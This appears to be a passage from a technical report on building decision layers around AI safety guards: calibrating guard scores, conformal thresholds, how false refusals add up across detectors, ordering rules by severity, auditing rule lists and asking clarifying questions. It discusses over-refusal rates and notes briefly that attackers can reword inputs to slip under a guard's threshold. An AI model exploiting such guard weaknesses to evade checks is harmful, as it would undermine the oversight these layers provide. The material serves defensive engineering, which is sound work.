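|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 76.8% | 89.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 74.4% | 88.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 69.8% | 86.4 | 8.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 69.1% | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 65.6% | 84.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 55.0% | 77.8 | 7.6 |

The models' thresholds range from 0.205 to 0.725. In the worst case, Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 F1 points when run at another model's threshold. RoBERTa-large, the gate that ranks inputs best, has by far the worst calibration. It works well with a threshold tuned for it on labelled data, but thresholds derived from costs would be meaningless on its scores.

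The same thresholds carried over very well to new data of the same kind. Choosing a threshold on one set of dialogues and applying it to another lowered F1 by an average of 0.16 points across 21 systems. A language model wrote the dialogues and labelled the pauses, so both sets are probably more uniform than real conversations. Still, the contrast suggests that an operator should choose thresholds again whenever the guard model changes, including when an outside provider changes it, which the operator may not hear about.

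A new input format can worsen calibration as much as a new model can. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on records of agents using tools and on cases to judge against a written policy. Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and replies, but 39 to 50 points on the three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. Every public guard in the study exceeded 30 points on at least one of the three.

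They produced UniGuard by training that model further on 1,000 safety cases rewritten as prompts, replies, conversations and agent records. For each version of a case, the training compares the model's confidence with the probability it gives to the correct label on other versions. The calibration penalty is twice as heavy for confidence above that probability as for confidence below it. To see how the penalty affects a system that sends uncertain cases to a person, Pham and colleagues used development data to choose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80 percent of cases automatically. They then applied the threshold to the three benchmarks, using guards trained with and without the penalty.

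| Benchmark | Decided automatically, no penalty | Decided automatically, with penalty | F1 on those cases, no penalty | F1 on those cases, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

The penalty keeps the review workload much closer to plan. An operator who planned for 2,000 reviews per 10,000 cases would get about 6,100 without the penalty and 2,400 with it. The version without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it decided, because it decided only the easy ones. Testing whether calibration helps the guard identify its own mistakes would require comparing the two versions when they decide the same share of cases.

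Published calibration figures can also depend on how researchers set up the guard. For the same small Qwen3Guard on the same OpenAI moderation benchmark, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5 points and Lek and colleagues report 28.8. Lek and colleagues ran the guard in its "strict" mode, which may explain the difference. An operator should measure calibration in the configuration it will use.

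### Scores piled up at zero and one

Some guards return scores with almost nothing for a threshold to separate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards for text and images. GuardReasoner-VL writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before it gives a verdict. Na's ResponseGuard generates no text and computes a probability in a single pass.

The reasoning guard gave 99.8 percent of cases a score of practically zero or one, so thresholds of 0.01 and 0.80 produce nearly the same outcomes as 0.3 and 0.6, and the layer hardly ever asks. When Na limited false positives to 1 percent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. The scores are probably this extreme because the guard gives its verdict after an argument that has already reached a conclusion, which makes the final word of the output nearly certain.

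The guard's verdicts were still good. Its F1 score was 78.7 for detecting harmful requests, compared with 75.9 for ResponseGuard, and 76.6 for detecting harmful replies, compared with ResponseGuard's 77.3. A developer could use its verdict as a yes-or-no field in the observation, but not as a probability.

ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5. Its error rate over all cases was 17.2 percent. When it abstained on the half of cases where it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell to 5.5 percent, so many of its errors were in cases with middle scores. Na tested only one reasoning guard this way, and others may behave differently.

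### Limiting false positives without probabilities

If a score can't serve as a probability, an operator can still limit how often legitimate inputs trigger a rule. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, do this for email with conformal prediction, a method that compares each new score with the scores of known examples. They take n emails confirmed as legitimate and score them with a fixed classifier. For a new email x with score s(x), they compute

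p-value(x) = (1 + the number of those n emails that score at least s(x)) ÷ (n + 1)

The p-value is a rank, unlike the probability p used earlier, and a small value means that few legitimate emails look as suspicious as the new one. If 11 of 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 12 ÷ 2,001, or about 0.006. The p-value then determines which of four ordered tiers applies.

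| p-value | Action | Legitimate emails that get this action or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Clear automatically | All |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Review by an analyst | At most 10% |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Escalation to a specialist | At most 1% |
| 0.005 or below | Automatic, reversible block | At most 0.5% |

The email in the example goes to a specialist.

The limits in the last column assume that a new legitimate email and the calibration emails are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new email is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the most suspicious 1 percent is at most 1 percent. The formula counts ties as higher scores, which raises the p-value and keeps the limit valid when many emails share a score. The limit doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, so even a useless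 classifier would satisfy it.

The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a small set can produce a rate above it. With 100 calibration emails, one classifier's false-positive rate averaged 0.6 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some sets led to rates above 1 percent. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 emails. With n emails, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the blocking tier can't be reached with fewer than 199.

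The experiment used 39,935 emails from public collections, including 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and 7,991 emails for testing. The "malicious" class is 71 percent spam and 29 percent phishing. One classifier was BERT, a small language model trained on part of the data. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were given each email and asked for the probability that it was phishing.

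BERT produced 1,176 distinct scores, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 11 and GPT-4o produced 10. Claude's two lowest scores were 0 and 0.05, and it gave no email a score between 0.3 and 0.7. One of the thresholds derived from costs is 0.01, and only emails that Claude scored at exactly 0 would fall below it.

Bista and colleagues set a target of 1 percent false positives and compared the conformal method with the usual practice of choosing a threshold on separate validation data.

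| Classifier | Usual threshold: false positives | Usual threshold: recall | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The choice of method makes little difference for BERT. For Claude Sonnet 4, conformal calibration lowers the false-positive rate from 0.040 to 0.008 and recall from 0.938 to 0.875. It changes the threshold but doesn't improve the classifier's ability to distinguish between emails. A developer who had the test labels could pick the same threshold directly.

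Temperature scaling made no difference to the two prompted models. It shifts the 11 values, but emails that shared a value still do, and the boundary falls in the same place. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities, made no difference either.

Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile for Claude Sonnet 4 depends on the cost of each kind of error and on how common malicious emails are. In a set of 10,000 emails, of which 2 percent are malicious, it avoids about 314 false positives but misses about 13 more malicious emails. At the earlier costs of 5 for a false refusal and 100 for a missed violation, it saves about 1,570 and adds about 1,260, a small net gain. If 5 percent are malicious, it saves about 1,520 and adds about 3,150, so the looser threshold is clearly better. The conformal method uses neither the costs nor the share of malicious emails,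 so an operator has to consider both when choosing the target.

GPT-4o's recall fell to 56.4 percent because its scores were coarse. The nearest boundary that met the 1 percent target was far stricter than the target required, and Bista and colleagues would not deploy the model at that setting. To get finer scores, they ran GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaged the results. This produced 105 distinct values and raised recall to 73.2 percent with 0.5 percent false positives, at three times the cost per email. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0 percent, but 17.2 percent of decisions then depended on the random number, which is unacceptable in a decision layer that should treat identical requests identically.

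The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may return finer scores. Phishing and spam also differ from requests to an assistant, so the recall figures are weak evidence of how well a guard would catch forbidden requests. The method's arithmetic still applies if an operator can collect confirmed legitimate requests. These are rarely a random sample, since they tend to be the ones that earlier filters let through or reviewers happened to check.

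The guarantee covers only the false-positive rate on legitimate inputs, not recall. An attacker who rewords malicious emails until they score low reduces recall without affecting the false-positive limit. The guarantee fails when legitimate traffic shifts. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested it on those from another collection, its false-positive rate was 2.1 percent against a target of 1 percent. GPT-4o, calibrated on the other collection and tested on Enron, reached 1.7 percent. If the calibration and test distributions of legitimate emails differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the limit rises from α to α + ε. With ε of 0.05, a 1 percent limit becomes 6 percent.

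### How false refusals add up

A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds low, but it applies to one detector, and a guard may run many. Suppose that ten detectors look for different violations, that each wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate requests, and that a flag from any of them leads to a refusal. If the errors are independent, a legitimate request passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The layer therefore refuses 9.6 percent of legitimate requests. For k detectors with a false-positive rate of f each, the share is

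1 − (1 − f)^k

which gives 4.9 percent for five detectors at 1 percent and 18.2 percent for twenty.

Real detectors aren't fully independent. If ten detectors each flag 1 percent of legitimate requests, the total can range from 1 percent, when they all flag the same requests, to 10 percent, when no two flag the same request. Detectors that react to similar wording will overlap to some extent, so an operator should measure the false refusal rate of the whole layer. Combining the scores before applying a threshold would also change that rate.

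False positives from repeated checks by one detector add up in the same way. A customer who sends ten messages, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false refusal, has a 9.6 percent chance of getting at least one. ResponseGuard can check a reply after every sentence and stop it once the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Na found that it interrupted 95.0 percent of harmful replies before they finished, but also 28.5 percent of harmless ones. In a ten-sentence reply, independent checks with a false-positive rate of 3.3 percent each would produce that 28.5 percent rate.

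To keep the total false positive rate at 1 percent, each of ten independent detectors has to stay at about 0.1 percent. How much a detector can catch at that rate depends largely on how finely graded its scores are. When Bista and colleagues set the target at 0.1 percent, BERT caught 96.8 percent of malicious emails, GPT-4o caught 56.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 4.0 percent.

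## Ordering the rules by severity

Several rules can apply at once, but the layer must produce one outcome. Suppose the shop's customer with two open orders has a fraud score of 0.85. Rules 2 and 4 then both apply, but rule 2's outcome is a refusal and rule 4's is a question. The customer gets the refusal only because rule 2 comes first in the list.

### Three ways to combine conditions

Write the rules as pairs (C₁, v₁), …, (Cₘ, vₘ), where each C is a condition on the guarded observation and each v is an outcome. A developer can combine conditions in three ways:

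- First match: the outcome is the v of the first pair whose C holds.
- Most severe wins: the layer checks every condition and picks the most severe v among the pairs whose C holds.
- Weighted sum: the layer computes S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from the scores x and fixed weights w, then compares S with one or more thresholds.

Under first match, the order of the rules is part of the policy. If rule 4 came before rule 2, the customer would have to say which order to cancel and then get the refusal anyway. If rule 5 came first, a customer with one open order and the same fraud score would get the cancellation.

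*Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses first match in customer-service software at financial institutions. A language model proposes a service and the object it concerns, such as a particular fund. Ordinary code then applies rules with priority numbers, and the matching rule with the lowest number decides whether the request goes ahead. If a rule blocks the proposed service, the code can't try the model's second choice, because that could let the blocked request through. On 200 test cases, the final route was correct 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for a single model call with the same rules in its prompt, a difference of four cases. A version without the rules chose the right service in 94.0 percent of cases but the right final route in only 41.0 percent, presumably because the route often depends on facts such as the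 customer's permissions.

A rule in a first-match list can be hard to understand on its own. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes an ordered list that controls an AI agent's tool calls. The fourth rule denies a call whose inputs don't fit the user's task, such as a transfer to a recipient that an attacker chose. It applies only to calls that have passed the first three rules, which check, among other things, that the request is comprehensible and that the tool suits the task. A genuine refund that uses the same tool doesn't match the fourth rule, and a later rule allows it. A reader has to go through every rule above that later one to know what it permits.

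With "most severe wins", nobody has to decide which rule comes first, but ties need a further rule. If a customer isn't signed in and two orders match, rules 3 and 4 both call for a question, and the layer can send only one. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), which describes policy software for companies' AI systems, ranks its three effects as deny, then approve, then allow, and gives precedence to the more specific policy when two have the same effect.

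A weighted sum can hide a serious problem when the score for an unrelated problem is low. With equal weights on the fraud and self-harm scores, the customer above gets 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.435, so a layer that refuses at 0.5 would let the request through. The low self-harm score is no evidence against fraud, yet averaging it with the fraud score nearly halves the result. Adding scores makes more sense when they are signs of the same problem. For example, a new device and a recently changed delivery address may together justify a refusal that neither justifies alone.

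If the rules are listed from most to least severe, "first match" and "most severe wins" always give the same outcome, because the first rule that holds is also the most severe one that holds. The developer gets a single outcome without a tie-breaker, and a lenient rule cannot pre-empt a strict one.

### How access-control languages settle conflicts

XACML, an access-policy language published by the standards organisation OASIS, lets an administrator choose how rules combine. Under its "deny-overrides" method, a single matching deny rule denies the request, which amounts to "most severe wins" with two outcomes. Its "first-applicable" method applies the first rule that matches. Another method, "only-one-applicable", works on whole policies and treats any overlap between them as an error.

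In Cedar, one of the two policy engines in Jing and colleagues' test, any matching forbid policy overrides every permit policy. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a photo that Kevin owns and has tagged "Private". One policy permits Jane to do anything with this photo. Another forbids anyone but the owner from viewing private photos. Both policies match when Jane tries to view the photo, so Cedar denies the request. A first-applicable rule would allow it, because the permit policy comes first in the example.

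Cedar's approach lets a reader understand a forbid policy without knowing which permit policies exist or will exist later. AWS, which developed Cedar, has used automated reasoning to prove that evaluation order never changes a decision. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same method for AI agents' tool calls, where a policy can also test the call's parameters.

The methods differ more when a rule fails. In the table, a rule "fails" when the software can't evaluate its condition, for example because a field is missing.

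| Method | A permit and a deny rule both match | No rule matches | A deny rule fails and a permit rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML, deny-overrides | Deny | "NotApplicable" | "Indeterminate" |
| XACML, first-applicable | Whichever comes first | "NotApplicable" | "Indeterminate" if the failed rule comes first, otherwise permit |
| XACML, permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| XACML, deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Permit |
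| Cedar | Deny | Deny | Permit |

The last column matters most for a decision layer, because its guard will sometimes fail. Cedar skips a policy that fails, so a broken forbid policy no longer blocks requests. The documentation defends this with the example of an application that works well with 100 policies. If one error meant denial, adding a faulty 101st policy could suddenly block every request. Cedar reports the error alongside the decision, and the application may then decide differently. Skipping failed policies seems reasonable for a product search. For refunds, a developer should check the error report or use a method like deny-overrides, where a failed deny rule can't result in a plain permit.

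First-applicable makes it easier to write exceptions to exceptions. For example, a developer might list three rules in this order: permit refunds that a supervisor has approved, deny refunds on gift cards, and permit refunds to signed-in customers. A supervisor can then approve a refund on a gift card. Under deny-overrides, the second rule would block every gift-card refund, so the developer would have to narrow it to gift cards without a supervisor's approval. Narrowing the rule is probably better anyway, because the exception then appears in the rule it weakens.

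*Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) compares such designs by working out which combinations of true and false conditions result in a permit. One of its formulas shows that if the default is to deny and permit rules override deny rules, a request is permitted exactly when it matches a permit rule, so deny rules have no effect. Similarly, permit rules have no effect if the default is to permit and deny rules override them.

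### One product's severity table

Cisco's *Actions matrix* documents how its security product DefenseClaw turns a finding into an action. Severity here grades the finding and not the outcome, so the table connects one ranking to the other. Operators can set different actions for prompts, for the model's replies (completions) and for tool calls, as in this example from the documentation:

| Severity of the finding | Prompt | Completion | Tool call |
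|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Block | Block | Block |
| High | Block | Warn | Block |
| Medium | Warn | Log | Warn |
| Low | Log | Log | Log |
| Info | Log | Log | Log |

"Warn" lets the content through but sends a notification and makes an audit entry. The settings for completions are looser because Cisco considers stopping a reply halfway worse for the user than blocking a request before it starts. In a separate "observe" mode, the product logs every finding and blocks nothing.

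Reading down the columns shows that a more severe finding never gets a milder action. Operators can't add a sixth severity level, which Cisco says keeps the table auditable. The table covers one finding at a time, so a developer who copies the design still has to decide how to handle a request with several findings. The obvious choice is to take the strictest action among them, but then three medium findings lead to the same warning as one.

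### A gate for a household robot

The gate by Sobczak and colleagues combines first match with a weighted sum. Call its three risk scores a for ambiguity, h for hallucination (things missing from the robot's map) and c for conflict with the map. The gate computes

R = 0.30a + 0.40h + 0.30c

and applies five cases in order:

| Case | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h > 0.80 or c > 0.85 | Reject |
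| 2 | a > 0.40 | Clarify |
| 3 | R ≤ 0.30 | Execute |
| 4 | 0.30 < R ≤ 0.70 | Clarify |
| 5 | R > 0.70 | Reject |

The limits in the first two cases are hard ceilings on individual scores. The limits on R are soft thresholds, which catch instructions with moderate risks of several kinds. For example, an instruction that scores 0.30 for ambiguity and 0.50 on each of the other two scores stays below every ceiling, but its R is 0.44, so the robot asks for clarification.

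Sobczak and colleagues show why the sum is not enough by itself. An instruction with a hallucination score of 0.9 and zeros for the other two risks has an R of only 0.36, which on its own would lead to a request for clarification, even though the robot's destination doesn't exist. The gate rejects the instruction because its hallucination score exceeds the ceiling of 0.80. Hallucination already has the largest of the three weights, and raising it would leave less for the other two risks, since the weights must add up to 1.

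They tested the system on 206 instructions for one 96-square-metre flat, using GPT-5.4-mini throughout. Two of the competing systems also plan with this model but have no separate gate. The simple planner sees a list of objects without their positions. The tool-using planner can look up objects and distances, and decides whether to execute, clarify or reject. The first six rows of the table give the percentage of correct decisions. The last row gives the percentage of multi-step instructions with an exactly correct plan.

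| Instructions | Number | With the gate | Tool-using planner | Simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 34 | 91.18 | 100.00 | 97.06 |
| Several steps | 61 | 72.13 | 78.69 | 93.44 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 87.80 | 58.54 | 78.05 |
| Object not on the map | 40 | 82.50 | 92.50 | 67.50 |
| Conflict with the map | 30 | 96.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |
| All | 206 | 83.98 | 82.04 | 84.95 |
| Several steps, plan exactly right | 61 | 42.62 | 65.57 | 80.33 |

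The overall figures correspond to 173, 169 and 175 correct decisions, which are too close to rank the systems, but the systems make different kinds of error. Of the 95 instructions that the robot should carry out, the system with the gate went ahead with 75, compared with 82 for the tool-using planner and 90 for the simple one. Of the 111 that it should question or reject, the system with the gate handled 98 correctly, compared with 87 and 85. Compared with the simple planner, it gained 13 correct decisions on faulty instructions and lost 15 on valid ones. That may be a good trade for a robot that can knock things over, but the benchmark doesn't measure the harm from each error. It also counts a question as wrong when the correct response is a rejection, although asking about a piano that doesn't exist is a much smaller mistake than driving off to find it.

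Caution explains only part of the gate's poor result on multi-step plans, although Sobczak and colleagues attribute the result to it. The system got 35 of these 61 instructions wrong, and in 18 of the 35 it went ahead with a wrong plan. The tool-using planner did so only 8 times. Since the gate doesn't write plans, the planner behind it probably caused much of the loss. This planner can also ask or reject after the gate has let an instruction through, so the results reflect the two components together. The experiment included no run without the ceilings, so it doesn't show how much they contribute.

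### Testing the published settings

Sobczak and colleagues don't analyse how the five cases interact. The calculations below are this report's own and use only the published weights and thresholds.

If an instruction conflicts with the map and its other two scores are zero, the robot never asks a question, because R can reach only 0.255 before the ceiling applies. At a conflict score of 0.84, R is 0.30 × 0.84 = 0.252, so the robot executes the instruction. At 0.86, the ceiling applies and the gate rejects it. This jump from the mildest outcome to the most severe is awkward because the score comes from a prompted language model, and the two prompted models in Bista and colleagues' phishing study returned only 10 or 11 distinct values each. On a scale like that, one step could decide whether the robot executes or refuses. Adding a case that asks for clarification when c is above, for example,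 0.50 would put a question between the two outcomes.

Hallucination has a narrow middle band in which the robot asks. When the other scores are zero, the robot executes at hallucination scores up to 0.75, asks above 0.75 and up to 0.80, and rejects above 0.80.

The fifth case never applies. An instruction gets past the first two only if a is at most 0.40, h at most 0.80 and c at most 0.85. The largest possible sum is then

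0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.12 + 0.32 + 0.255 = 0.695

which is below the threshold of 0.70. A sum above 0.70 can still occur, for example with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which give 0.73. But the ambiguity score of 0.9 triggers the second case first, so the robot asks for clarification. An operator who raised the last threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would see no change at all.

The unused case is harmless until an operator adjusts the settings, which Sobczak and colleagues encourage operators to do to match their tolerance for risk. Suppose a cautious operator lowers the last threshold to 0.65, and an instruction arrives with all three scores exactly at their ceilings. R is 0.695, so the gate now rejects the instruction. If the ambiguity score rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the second case takes precedence over the sum, and the gate asks for clarification instead. This is an inversion,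 because the instruction is riskier by the gate's own measure but gets a milder response.

Changing the weights can cause the same fault. With weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, the largest sum that gets past the ceilings is 0.7125. The fifth case can then apply, and the inversion appears, even at the original threshold of 0.70.

### Why severity order prevents inversions

Two conditions together prevent inversions. Each rule must hold only when certain scores exceed their thresholds, with higher scores meaning more risk, and the rules must be ordered from most to least severe. The last rule always holds and has the mildest outcome.

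To prove this, let rule i be the first rule that holds for an observation x, and let x′ be the same observation with one or more scores raised and none lowered. Every score that was above its threshold still is, so rule i also holds for x′. The first rule that holds for x′ is therefore rule i or one above it. The rules above rule i are at least as severe, so the outcome for x′ is at least as severe as the outcome for x.

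The argument also covers conditions that join several comparisons with "and" or "or", since raising scores can't make any of those comparisons false. It covers weighted sums with no negative weights, because raising a score can't lower such a sum. Masoumzadeh and colleagues, who study true-or-false conditions, call a set of situations "upward-closed" if making more conditions true never takes a situation out of the set. The proof works because the situations where each rule holds form an upward-closed set.

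The robot's gate breaks both requirements. Its third case holds when R is low, and its fifth is a rejection below two clarifications and an execution. In severity order, the gate would be:

1. Reject if h > 0.80, c > 0.85 or R > 0.70.
2. Clarify if a > 0.40 or R > 0.30.
3. Execute otherwise.

An operator can now change any threshold or non-negative weight without causing an inversion. Some instructions now have different outcomes. For example, the one with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 used to lead to a question and now leads to a rejection. An operator who prefers to ask about such instructions can delete "R > 0.70" from the first rule. The resulting gate has three rules instead of five and the same outcomes as the published settings, which therefore contain no inversion.

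The shop's list doesn't fit the pattern either, since rule 5 cancels the order and rule 6, below it, hands the customer to a person. The guarantee still holds for the two risk scores if the crisis message counts as a refusal. Rules 3 to 6 don't use these scores, so raising either one can change the outcome only by triggering rule 1 or 2. The intent score works in the opposite direction, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.96 changes the outcome from a handover to a cancellation. It should, because this score measures the guard's confidence about what the customer wants, not how risky the request is.

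If the list ends with the mildest outcome, a request that no rule covers goes through. Cao and colleagues accept this risk and end their rules with an explicit "allow". The shop's arrangement is safer because it permits an action only when a specific rule allows it and sends everything else to a person.

The proof also assumes that every score exists. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes software that compiles written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, separates two types of rule because facts can be missing. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, so if the relevant fact is missing, the call goes through silently. A "precondition" rule blocks the call until its condition holds, so a missing fact blocks it. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. In a list of risk scores, a developer can get the same effect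 by treating a missing score as above its threshold.

### Checking a rule list

A program can check for all of these faults before the layer handles any requests, because the observation has a fixed set of fields. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, did this for eight rules that grade a model's replies for use as training data. A language model first fills in ten attributes, such as the topic of the prompt, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the reply is a refusal. The rules then assign one of five verdicts, ranging from "helpful compliance" to "harmful compliance". These rules work on fixed fields like those of a decision layer, although the system doesn't handle live requests.

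Lyu and Rahmani checked eight rules with a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values can satisfy a set of conditions. The rules form 28 pairs, and in 25 of them the two rules have different verdicts. Lyu and Rahmani found that the two rules in such a pair can never both apply. Because the rules never conflict, rearranging them cannot introduce a fault. They also used the solver to confirm that each rule can apply in at least one case.

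They then checked all 5,120 possible combinations of attributes and found 476 to which no rule applies, so the system gives no verdict. The rules imply that 384 of these have a topic the system classes as out of scope, such as gambling. The other 92 have a sensitive topic but no request for a method or steps, and no educational, historical or fictional framing. A plain question about why people join hate groups would fall into this second category, and users probably ask such questions often. Only 5 of the study's 481 pairs of replies included a reply that no rule covered, but the researchers had drawn those pairs from ones the rules could already grade, so the gaps may matter more in ordinary use.

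For an ordered list like the shop's, a developer should run three checks:

| Fault | What the program searches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | An observation for which no condition holds | The 476 combinations in Lyu and Rahmani's system |
| Unreachable rule | A rule whose condition never holds unless an earlier one does too | The fifth case of the robot's gate |
| Inversion | Two observations, where the second has a higher risk score and a milder outcome | The robot's gate with its last threshold at 0.65 |

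The check for unreachable rules has to account for the earlier rules. Lyu and Rahmani checked only whether each rule's own condition can hold, which finds conditions that contradict themselves. The robot's fifth case would pass that check, because R is 1 when all three scores are 1.

A default action ensures that every request gets an outcome, but it can also hide the need for another rule. The developer should list the kinds of requests that reach the default and check whether it suits each one. For example, if a shop's customer asks to change a delivery address and no rule covers this, rule 6, the default, sends the customer to a person. That works for a few requests a day, but if there are hundreds, the shop needs a rule for address changes.

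Inversions are easy to find by brute force when there are few scores. If each of the robot's three scores moves in steps of 0.01, there are 101³ observations, or about 1.03 million. A program can compute the outcome for each one and compare it with the outcomes after raising each score by one step in turn. Checking single steps is enough, because if the outcome becomes milder as scores rise from one observation to another, it must become milder at some step on the way. A dozen scores produce too many combinations for this, so a developer would need to use a solver or rely on severity order.

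None of these checks shows that a rule is good. Lyu and Rahmani note that their rule R5 gives the verdict "harmful compliance" to any substantive answer when the topic is sensitive and the user asks for a method. The attributes don't record whether the answer gave harmful instructions or suggested something safe, so the rule can't treat the two differently.

### Recording which rule fired

If the layer stores the observation and the identifier of the deciding rule, a developer can reconstruct any decision later. Lyu and Rahmani store the attributes, the verdicts and the applied rules for every pair of replies. From these records they reproduced all 465 preference labels without calling the language model again. One pair responds to a request for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One reply gives examples and the other declines. The record lists the topic as harmless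 for both replies, with rule R6 ("helpful compliance") applied to the first and rule R1 ("unjustified refusal") to the second. A reader who disagrees with the result can say whether the topic, the rule or the ranking of verdicts is wrong.

Permitted requests need an identifier as well. Cao and colleagues name their final "allow" rule, so the log shows that the software checked the whole list and no rule blocked the request. Without that name, an allowed request could look the same as one the software never checked. *NOMOS* attaches the exact sentence of the written policy to each rule, and a blocked call returns an error that identifies both. In Cisco's product, the audit entry also identifies the version of the table in use. Recording the version is even more important for an ordered list, since "rule 4" may refer to a different rule after the next edit.

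The identifier can mislead when more than one rule holds. In Lyu and Rahmani's system, rules R3 and R9 both assign "justified refusal", and the log records only R3 when both apply. R9 holds for 100 combinations of attributes, and R3 also holds for 96 of those. If R3 were removed, R9 would produce the same verdict for those 96, but somebody reading the log would conclude that R9 hardly ever matters. Cedar avoids this problem by returning every forbid policy that contributed to a denial. A first-match layer could do something similar by continuing through the list after it has decided, and logging the other rules that hold without acting on them.

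A complete record can still contain wrong inputs. Lyu and Rahmani compared the language model's attributes with the majority view of six human raters on 200 prompts. Of the 182 prompts with a usable comparison, the model wrongly marked 43 as asking for step-by-step instructions. If such a prompt is on a sensitive topic and the reply refuses, R3 can classify the refusal as justified, and anyone checking the log will find that R3 was applied correctly to its inputs. For 8 of the 200 prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the fields, so there were no attributes to record. All 8 were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marks as harmful and about self-harm.

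## When the layer asks for clarification

The threshold calculation assumed that one question, with a penalty of 1, settles whether the layer should permit a request. A real question may or may not settle this, depending on the source of the layer's uncertainty.

### Three reasons for doubt

A request can be ambiguous, as when a customer with two orders writes "cancel my order". It can lack a detail, as when a customer asks to change the delivery address without giving the new one. A request can also be clear and complete but possibly harmful. For example, after signing in, either the account's owner or a thief could send the same message redirecting an expensive order to an address the shop has never seen.

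Asking the user usually resolves an ambiguity or fills in a missing detail, because the user knows the answer and gains nothing by hiding it. Often only the user can supply it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes that a robot given an ambiguous instruction cannot verify which reading the user means. In the household robot's test, the system with the gate handled ambiguous instructions best.

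*GIST-CMTF* (2026), which describes a method for choosing the tools an AI agent may use, defines each clarifying question by what it resolves. One question specifies an ambiguous goal, another identifies a missing entity, and another confirms a missing permission. If someone else, such as a supervisor, has to give the permission, looking it up is still better than asking the user.

If the doubt is about purpose, the person who knows the answer may have a reason to lie. With the earlier losses of 100 for permitting a forbidden request, 5 for refusing a legitimate one and 1 for asking, and a 0.2 probability that the request is forbidden, the expected loss is 20 for permitting and 4 for refusing. Asking would reduce it to 1 if the answer were reliable.

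Now suppose that harmful askers always give the innocent answer. Everyone then gives the same answer, so p stays at 0.2 and refusing is still the best next step. Asking first raises the expected loss of refusing from 4 to 5. Believing the answer would give an expected loss of 21.

Real cases will often lie between these extremes. If a share t of harmful askers give the innocent answer and the layer permits everyone who gives it, the expected cost is

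1 + 100 × 0.2 × t = 1 + 20t

The expected loss from asking is below 4 only if t is below 0.15, so more than 85 percent of harmful askers would have to reveal their intent. The requirement is looser when harm is rarer. At p = 0.05, the expected loss is 4.75 for refusing and 1 + 5t for asking, so asking is better even if nearly three quarters of harmful askers lie.

*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) builds this kind of calculation into an agent that decides whether to accept a user's correction. It assigns penalties to accepting a false correction, rejecting a true one, and asking for clarification. The agent asks only if the value of the information exceeds a cut-off. If asking and the best fixed response are tied, the agent doesn't ask.

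It's hard to know t in practice, but people who want harmful help do disguise their requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives this as a reason refusal training can fail, and proposes limiting the answer instead. A general explanation of a biological process can be safe whoever reads it, even if detailed instructions would not be. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether models adjust their help this way, using sets of prompts in which the task stays roughly the same but the intent is benign, dual-use (serving either legitimate or harmful ends) or malicious. A rule-based layer can also offer a restricted outcome, such as having the shop deliver the expensive order only to an address already on the account.

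A question about purpose becomes useful again when a program can check the answer. The shop can send a code to the phone number on the customer's record and ask her to enter it. A thief who claims to be the owner usually can't produce the code. The program then records the result as a field in the observation.

### Asking without generating text

The shop's question about two open orders follows a loop that needs no generated text:

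1. Look up the candidates in trusted records.
2. Insert them into the fixed question.
3. Accept only a choice from the list, which should include "none of these".
4. Add the choice to the observation and run the rules again from the top.

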